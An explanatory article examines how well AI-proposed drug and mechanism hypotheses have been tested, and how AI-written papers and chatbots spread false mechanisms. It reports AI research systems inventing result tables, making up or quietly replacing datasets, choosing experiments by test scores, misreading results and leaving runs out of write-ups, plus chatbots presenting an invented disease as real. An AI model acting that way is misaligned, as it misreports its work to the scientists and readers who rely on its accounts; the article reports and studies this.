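Laboratories have now tested dozens of hypotheses from AI systems, and many of the proposed drugs affected cells. But few of the experiments tested whether the drugs worked for the reason the AI gave.

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of the best-known examples, Google's Co-Scientist and the nonprofit FutureHouse's Robin, the predecessor of Kosmos. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams want their systems to assist scientists rather than replace them. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that most of the hypotheses were simple claims that a certain drug would work for a certain disease.

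### GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer

The breast cancer experiment by Abdel-Rehim and colleagues came out a year earlier and used the older GPT-4. It was small, but the team published a score for every drug pair, so readers can count the failures. In the first round, five of the 12 pairs worked better than either drug alone. GPT-4 then received a summary of the results and proposed four new pairs, three of which had positive scores. The team also retested three of the first-round successes, and all stayed positive.

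The controls make these counts harder to interpret. One established cancer combination, doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, scored 1.02, but another, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored −2.59, worse than nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs. Drugs also commonly harm cancer cells in a dish, as 12 of the 18 non-cancer drugs did on their own. Without the highest dose, six harmed the cancer cells and eight harmed the non-cancerous ones.

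For one pair that passed both rounds, GPT-4 proposed that dipyridamole, a blood thinner, raises the level of a signalling molecule called cAMP, and that this rise helps mebendazole, a drug against parasites, stop cells dividing. The team measured only how many cells survived, so it did not test this mechanism. Researchers could do so by raising cAMP another way and checking whether mebendazole becomes more effective. The team also noticed that GPT-4 explained why the pairs would spare non-cancerous cells by simply negating its reasons why they would kill cancer cells.

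### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several agents, all based on Google's Gemini 2.0, then work in a loop:

1. A Generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
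2. A Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one at a time.
3. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner.
4. An Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.
5. A Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

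The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)],

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

In Co-Scientist, a language model, Gemini, decides the contests between hypotheses, so the ratings measure how persuasive a hypothesis is to Gemini, not whether it is true. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system ran for longer. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in quality, but hypotheses could also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as happened when Yang and Shi used an optimiser to maximise a judge's approval.

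Human experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist. For 11 research goals, the experts who had set the goals ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random ordering would average 2.5.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

The table shows how many of Co-Scientist's drugs and targets the researchers tested. "Worked" means a drug reduced the survival of leukaemia cells or the signs of scarring in liver tissue.

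| Hypotheses | Who chose which to test | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first set | Oncologists, from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Experts, from a ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Leukaemia drug combinations | Not described in the main text | 7 | Mixed results |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | Experts, from the top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 |

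The oncologists favoured drugs that act on several disease processes and have a plausible mechanism in leukaemia. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin worked, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins, which block the same enzyme in cholesterol production. Pravastatin may enter leukaemia cells less easily, or cerivastatin may kill them in some other way. The survival counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

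Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved cell survival at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in every leukaemia line but one. But an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit from binimetinib alone in heavily pretreated patients with RAS gene mutations. Co-Scientist first suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, because the body breaks it down in a way that avoids dangerous interactions with antifungal drugs. This may be true, but it is no reason to expect binimetinib to work in patients like those in the earlier trial.

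KIRA6 was the only success among the three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in leukaemia. It blocks IRE1α, an enzyme that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. The table shows the concentration that halved survival in each cell line, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
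| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a leukaemia cells and non-leukaemia TK6 cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than TK6, so a dose high enough to kill them would probably harm the cells the drug should spare even more. The paper reports that the other two drugs, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, but KIRA6 would have looked weak in those cells too.

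Gottweis and colleagues suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. They inferred this from the differences between the cell lines, so it still needs to be tested on other cells.

The experiments showed that KIRA6 reduces the survival of some leukaemia cells, but they did not show that it does so by blocking IRE1α, because a drug can bind to several proteins. Researchers could test this by deleting the gene for IRE1α from KG-1a cells and adding KIRA6 again. If the edited cells died at the same dose, the proposed mechanism would be false.

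When combined, the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some combinations did so and others interfered. Gottweis and colleagues attribute this to genetic differences between the two cell lines and call for further experiments on the mechanism.

For liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, Co-Scientist proposed targets that affect how cells switch genes on and off, along with drugs that act on those targets. Drugs for two of the three selected targets reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory, without poisoning the cells. These results are better evidence for a mechanism than the leukaemia results, because the proposed targets determined which drugs to try. But one of the successful drugs, the existing cancer drug vorinostat, blocks several related enzymes, so its success does not show which one matters.

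### A mechanism for gene transfer between bacteria

In the bacterial study, the hypothesis was a mechanism. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, carry their DNA in a protein shell and use a tail to get it into a bacterium. Bacteria contain stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own shells and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs reach so many species.

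The researchers had already found the answer but not yet published it, so they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs enter different bacteria by using tails from different phages, as the researchers had found. Because experiments had tested this mechanism as well as the effect, this is Co-Scientist's clearest success in explaining something.

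Critics object that part of the answer was already known. A 2023 paper by the same group in *Cell Host & Microbe* showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The new finding was that they can use tails from phages that infect other species. Co-Scientist can search the web, so it could have found the first part and inferred the second. This makes the hypothesis less original but doesn't affect whether it is true. The difficulty of the remaining step is hard to judge, because such steps tend to look easy afterwards.

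The same objection applies to both *Nature* papers. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) describes a commentary in which Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observes that their successful hypotheses largely recombine published facts. This can be an advantage, because a mechanism with only one untested link has fewer ways to be wrong.

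### Robin and macular degeneration

Dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss, affects the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE). This layer of cells supports the eye's light-sensing cells, partly by engulfing the material they shed, a process called phagocytosis.

In the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Robin only the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible disease mechanisms and chose to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing compounds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked them by comparing 300 pairs. On average, 7.25 of Claude's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, so its ranking largely reproduced expert opinion.

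People carried out the experiments. In the first round, Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin's literature search had already found a paper reporting that effect in RPE cells, so the discovery was not new. Robin then proposed a second set of drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but the preprint describes this background as minimal, so it should not explain the gap. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* version gives 1.89-fold. Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but at 100 micromolar, compared with 20 for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge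 that a definitive comparison would need more doses.

Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells engulf fragments of light-sensing cells, as they do in the eye, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because these were available.

Robin proposed investigating the mechanism by measuring which genes become more or less active. ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, became about three times as active. The abstract describes this as an experiment on how ripasudil works, but the team had treated the cells with Y-27632. Because both drugs block the same enzyme, ripasudil may have the same effect on ABCA1, but this experiment did not show that.

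| Claim | Did the preprint's experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| Ripasudil increases phagocytosis | Yes, with beads and cultured cells |
| It works partly by making ABCA1 more active | No. The team measured ABCA1 after giving Y-27632 but did not change ABCA1 itself |
| Increasing phagocytosis slows dry macular degeneration | No |

The change in ABCA1 was highly statistically significant, but it could be a result of phagocytosis or an unrelated side effect of the drug. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work must show whether anything that increases phagocytosis changes the same genes. A direct test would be to switch off ABCA1, add ripasudil and see whether phagocytosis still increases.

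The claim about treating the disease needs to be tested in a clinical trial. Encainide and flecainide also had the intended immediate effect, suppressing extra heartbeats, but they increased deaths.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues added an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) when the *Nature* paper came out. The update reports tests in primary human RPE stem cells, which are closer to the cells in the eye. Robin had also proposed that KL001, an experimental drug, could increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. An increase in phagocytosis after KL001 would not by itself show that the altered rhythm caused it.

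According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers agree that the drug needs further validation. One of them, Andrew White, welcomed comments that the idea was "obvious in retrospect" because he took them to mean that people believed it.

### Can readers calculate a failure rate?

Counting only single drugs and liver targets, six of Co-Scientist's 11 tested hypotheses worked. With so few tests, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. That rate reflects the experts' choices as well as Co-Scientist's. The oncologists left 25 of the 30 top-ranked leukaemia drugs untested, and those might have failed more often. Researchers would have to test a random sample of Co-Scientist's proposals to measure its own failure rate. They would also have to test drugs that oncologists had chosen without it to learn whether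 it helped.

For Robin, even the number of tests is unclear. The preprint describes five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, while Rodriques and colleagues give ten for the first round. The preprint's list of drug concentrations contains 20 treatments, which fits ten in each round. The preprint names Y-27632 and ripasudil as successes but does not say how many treatments failed. Some failures may be false negatives, because the team planned to test each drug at only one concentration.

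Neither paper reports how often the proposed mechanisms were wrong. Apart from the gene-transfer hypothesis, the experiments mainly tested effects rather than mechanisms, so readers cannot tell how many of the successful drugs came with a false explanation.

### A CRISPR-like pattern with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported an enzyme system whose function was still unknown. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system in which short RNAs, copied from an array of DNA repeats, guide proteins to matching genetic material. Scientists have adapted it to edit genes.

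Zhang Mengran (2026) of China's *Science and Technology Daily* describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an enzyme from a phage. It compared them with known systems, searched the literature and passed the case to human researchers.

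Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the array's repeated units are about 200 DNA letters long and sit near a partner gene. During infection with a *Staphylococcus* phage, the array produces separate RNAs. They suggest that these RNAs direct the reverse transcriptase. The experiment supports the claim that the array is active, but the RNAs' guiding role is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by removing the array and seeing what the enzyme can no longer do.

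The resemblance to CRISPR makes a similar function plausible, but repeats can have other functions. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known and only the pattern around it was reported as new. It describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, was more positive, calling the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology and saying that the arrays deserve further study.

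The discovery's novelty is also in dispute. In an October CNN report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his former team in Copenhagen had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

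The system's function was still unknown in early October, and no one seems to have reported it since. CRISPR's function took much longer to establish. Researchers first described its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help protect bacteria from phages until 2007.

### Why checking costs more in biology

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language and reject the proof if any step does not follow. This checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion, whereas most of the drug experiments checked only the conclusion. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the result is interesting. But *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI scientists, concludes that the gap between producing and verifying ideas nearly disappears where there is an exact check that takes little effort.

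Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A drug may fail because the hypothesis is false or because the dose or cell line was wrong, and it may work for a reason other than the one hypothesized.

A mechanism with several links also needs several experiments. For ripasudil to preserve sight in the proposed way, it must block ROCK in the eye, blocking ROCK must increase phagocytosis, the cells must clear more debris, and clearing debris must slow the disease. If each link had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Researchers who test only the second link could spend years developing better ROCK blockers before a clinical trial shows that the last link is false.

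Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin's developers estimate the system cuts the mental work in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to less than two. But a language model cannot shorten the week that the RPE cells needed to mature before each phagocytosis test.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites Codreanu and colleagues' September 2026 survey of 637 scientists. In the survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

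Automated laboratories could help. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a September 2026 paper, predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they remove such bottlenecks. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that current systems are mostly limited to automating some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder.

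Fang and colleagues propose that scientists keep choosing the experiments while AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. If the record also included untested and failed hypotheses, and listed effects separately from mechanisms, readers could calculate the failure rates missing from the *Nature* papers.

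## False mechanisms in peer review

In February 2024, the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article whose AI-generated diagrams showed a signalling pathway that does not exist. The errors were obvious, and one of the peer reviewers had objected to the figures. False mechanisms are harder to find in competently written papers, where the evidence against them may appear only in the code.

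### The JAK/STAT diagrams

*Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) reviewed research on the stem cells that produce sperm. JAK/STAT is a real pathway that carries signals from outside a cell to its genes. A molecule binds to a receptor on the cell's surface and activates enzymes called JAKs. These attach phosphate groups to STAT proteins, which pair up, enter the nucleus and switch genes on.

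The caption of the article's second figure lists these steps correctly, but the picture does not show them. Guo and colleagues disclosed in the text that the figures were made with the image generator Midjourney. According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, a picture of a rat had labels such as "testtomcels" and "Dissisilcied", and three more figures supposedly showed signalling pathways.

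*Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024) reports that one of the article's two reviewers raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes. The authors did not respond, but the journal accepted the article six weeks after receiving it. Frontiers did not say what the other reviewer thought. Readers complained, and Frontiers retracted the article three days after publication. The journal could have avoided the mistake by waiting for the authors' answer.

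The notice, *Retraction* (2024), mentions only the figures, but the text also contains an error that, unlike the rat, looks normal to anyone who does not know the drug involved. The text calls leucovorin an alkylating agent, a type of drug that damages DNA, and lists it with X-rays as a treatment that kills many sperm-producing cells. Leucovorin is a form of folate that doctors use to protect healthy cells during some kinds of chemotherapy. The paper discloses AI use only for the images, so this may be a human mistake.

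### An AI-written paper that reviewers liked

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the system. A longer version, which lists the team as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), examines the system's failures in detail.

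With the organisers' permission, the team chose three of 37 AI-written drafts and submitted them unedited to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions.

The successful paper tested a way to help a neural network solve new arithmetic problems by combining operations it had already learned. The method penalised large changes in the network's representation from one step of a problem to the next, but the penalty did not help.

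The reviewers spotted a gap in the mechanism, asking why such a penalty should help at all. But they missed two problems that the developers later found:

- The code applied the penalty to the numbers representing each input symbol, but the unclear text could suggest that it acted on the network's internal memory. The reviewer who gave the highest score understood it that way, and so praised an idea that the experiment had not tested.
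- About 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data. A network could answer these from memory, which made the test a poor measure of how well it handled new problems.

Suppose the network remembers every training answer and solves a share *a* of the new problems. Its measured accuracy is then

0.57 + 0.43*a*.

If the penalty raised *a* from 50% to 60%, measured accuracy would rise only from 78.5% to 82.8%. The overlap could therefore hide more than half of a real improvement. The negative result may still be correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than the reviewers could tell from the paper.

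Another AI Scientist paper, written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported a real improvement but gave a doubtful explanation. The system modified a program that generates points in simple shapes, such as a dinosaur. It added one branch for the overall shape and another for local detail, and the program's error on the dinosaur fell from 0.989 to 0.862. But the layer meant to give the second branch a more detailed input had almost no effect because of a coding error. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the branches may have helped by specialising in some other way, but nobody has tested this. The review from the team's own AI reviewer included a question about the layer but only partly identified the problem.

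### The developers' list of failures

The table lists some of the common failures that Yamada and colleagues describe, with the way each could produce a false mechanism.

| Failure | Possible false mechanism |
|---|---|
| The code contains a subtle error | The paper explains a method that the program did not use |
| The experiment compares models of different sizes or running times | The paper credits a new idea with a gain that came from a larger model or more computing |
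| Information about the correct answers leaks into the model's input | The paper explains an improvement that does not exist |
| The system misreads a result | The paper explains a change in the wrong direction |
| The system invents a result | The paper explains something that nobody measured |

In the paper about generating shapes, the system misread a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement". The first version, *The AI Scientist* (2024), sometimes made up an entire table of results for experiments it had not run. The developers largely fixed this by telling it to include only results it had observed.

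Yamada and colleagues also say that the system cannot judge whether a strange result is a bug or an important discovery. It can therefore mistake a bug for a discovery. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of an early version, shows how this could happen. The system planned to compare four values of a setting, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code used 2 every time. Any difference between the four results would have come from chance, and any explanation of why one value worked best would have been false.

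The developers advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints for further research and not to take their content at face value. They expect better models to fix many of these problems. The version that wrote the workshop papers used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Made-up data and missing logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. Each had to train a program to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data without telling the systems. Even a program that knew the rule would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be a warning sign.

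Four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%. In these runs and one other, the system used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Made-up data would not contain the reversed answers, which could explain the near-perfect scores. Agent Laboratory also replaced or reduced the data in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the papers from those runs disclosed this, and some of the AI Scientist's papers did not either, so readers would have assumed the results came from the original dataset.

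Both systems also used test scores when choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the worst candidate by the other measures had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never chose it when the scores were in their original order. Choosing experiments this way favours results that are good by chance, which the system then writes an explanation for.

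Luo and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check projects for four kinds of flaw. They first gave it only the finished paper, then also the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step. Half of the projects had the flaw being checked for, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, paper with logs and code |
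|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. Logs and code helped considerably, but the model still missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 papers were flawed, it would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound papers, and someone would have to examine all 35.

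The comparison probably exaggerates how much logs and code help. When a flaw was rare, Luo and colleagues planted it in a project's code and logs. They do not mention changing the paper, so it may have contained no sign of the flaw for the model to find. They also did not test human reviewers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) adds that the two systems were early and lacked modern coding tools. But the main result agrees with the later test of Kosmos, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found far more altered claims when it could read the notebooks.

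Checking the code can also show whether a paper describes the method that was actually used. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four research projects, three of which failed. In one, the agent was supposed to build a program that plans ahead, but the agent switched to a simpler method when training took too long. A paper based on the original plan would have credited the results to a planning component that the program no longer contained.

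Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for AI-generated papers. Of 24 research systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% already came with code, but only 38% came with the logs or random seeds (the starting numbers for random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Complete logs show which experiments a system ran, but a reviewer still has to decide whether those experiments could have distinguished the proposed mechanism from competing ones.

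### Reviewers who had studied the same question

Most reviewers have a few hours for a paper and may not know its exact subject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), used reviewers who had already spent months on the same question. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded each result as a conference submission.

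Both graders rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. The agent tried six measures based on the model's internal activity, found no advantage and concluded that such signals do not help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", because other signals might have worked. Language models seldom propose "no effect" as a hypothesis, but this agent accepted it after too few tests.

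AI reviewers had raised the same objection. The agents asked for AI reviews throughout the project, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. Its final review noted that the failure of six measures did not rule out all the others. But it listed this serious problem among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

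Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, which is encouraging after the earlier results from Luo and colleagues. But in Epoch AI's test, Sol left repeated training runs out of its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues also tried Sol on one of their two questions, and it failed in much the same ways as Opus 4.8.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches, as the scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues did. However, the faults they identified, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, do not depend on that preference.

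### Two papers a month

Careful reviews like these take days, while the number of papers keeps growing. On arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, volunteer moderators screen submissions without checking every result. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support requests.

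On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Under this limit, one person would need almost 16 years to post the 380 finance papers that a model wrote in about 12 hours.

Submissions rose anyway, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen even faster without it. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the cap began that large teams can get around it by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

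A limit on the number of submissions also cannot distinguish a productive scientist from someone who posts generated papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time moderators have, even though AI lets researchers do more real work. Rejected submissions count towards the limit too.

arXiv has another rule that concerns content. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Journals need such checks as well, since one published an article that cited an invented disease. But a false mechanism with real references would pass.

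### Human mistakes and AI reviewers

People also publish wrong mechanisms, and human review was unreliable before AI-written papers arrived. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers, and the second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

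Cheap papers make this inconsistency a bigger problem, even if they contain no more errors than other papers. The second committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. If a rejected paper had the same chance at each of four further conferences, and their decisions were independent, its chance of getting into at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁴ = 53%.

A very poor paper would do worse than this, but authors who can generate papers in minutes can submit many, and readers see only the ones that are accepted.

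AI reviewers could help with the reviewing load. Yamada and colleagues built one using OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them. They compared its decisions with those of the conference ICLR and say it performs about as well as human reviewers. But it makes different mistakes, as the table shows.

| Reviewer | Accepted, out of papers the conference accepted | Accepted, out of papers the conference rejected |
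|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee, 2021 | 48% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 | 83% | 45% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% |

The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee had accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of those that ICLR had rejected. The AI reviewer's low specificity is the more serious weakness for catching false mechanisms. In a smaller test, telling the model to reject papers when uncertain lowered the share of rejected papers it accepted from 45% to 18%, though it also rejected more of the papers that had been accepted. All these figures measure agreement with conference decisions, and a conference can accept a paper with a false mechanism or reject one with a true mechanism.

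AI reviewers have also accepted unsound papers in tests, and they can disagree about whether even an ordinary submission has flaws. Trehan and Chopra's one successful project produced a paper, which three AI reviewers and one person assessed for a conference on AI-written research. One AI reviewer gave it a 6 (strong accept) and found no significant weaknesses. The person and the other two AI reviewers gave it a 4 (borderline accept) and criticised its narrow scope and limited comparisons.

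AI review is more useful for finding specific problems than for deciding whether to accept a paper. A model can compare a paper with thousands of lines of code and logs, which would take a person days. It could flag overlap between the test and training data, or a planning component that is missing from the program. A human reviewer can then check the flagged problem and decide whether it undermines the explanation.

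## When a proposed mechanism becomes misinformation

Misinformation is false information that people or machines pass on as fact, whether or not anyone means to deceive. In 2024, researchers in Sweden invented an eye condition and a cause for it, and within weeks chatbots were telling users that both were real. In other cases, a chatbot itself supplied the argument.

### An eye condition blamed on blue light

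Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition with sore eyes and pink eyelids that they blamed on blue light from screens. She teaches students how language models work, and in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that few of them knew where the training text comes from. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. She wanted an example she could trace from a mention online to a chatbot's answer.

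The team gave the condition a fake researcher at a fake university, because she expected both to count as credible sources. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, went online on 26 April 2024 and claimed that the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a program could detect it with 92% accuracy. Even if the disease existed and the program were right 92% of the time for both affected and healthy people, only about one in 7,800 of its positive results would be correct.

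The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and described a randomised trial. Fifty people supposedly spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for 28 days. Their eyelid pigmentation rose by 15%, compared with less than 2% in the control group. The proposed mechanism was that blue light stimulates melanocytes, the skin cells that make the pigment melanin.

This resembles real biology, since sunlight darkens skin by making melanocytes produce more melanin. But the preprint gives the wavelength of its blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. Melanin usually turns skin brown, but the supposed symptom was a pink hue. In the table of baseline measurements, the exposure group has an average pinkness score of 7 and the control group has a 4, so the groups already differed before the exposure began.

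Readers without medical training had easier clues. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The preprint describes its participants as "made-up" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) mentions an acknowledgment thanking a professor with a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and points out that names ending in "-mania" are psychiatric terms.

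### What the chatbots answered

The table shows answers that the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* in April 2026. It relies on summaries of them by Smithsonian magazine and the American Council on Science and Health.

| Date | Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot | Bixonimania is "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| April 2024 | Google's Gemini | Too much blue light causes it, and users should see an eye doctor |
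| April 2024 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | It told users whether their symptoms could be bixonimania |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT | The name is probably made up, fringe or pseudoscientific |
| A few days later | ChatGPT | It is a "proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis" (dark circles around the eyes) linked to blue light |
| March 2026 | Copilot | It is not a widely recognised diagnosis, but articles and case reports describe it |

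Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that Perplexity's AI search engine also treated the condition as real. OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. The answers from March 2026 were more cautious than the earlier ones, but ChatGPT reversed itself within days, so a user could not rely on getting a cautious answer.

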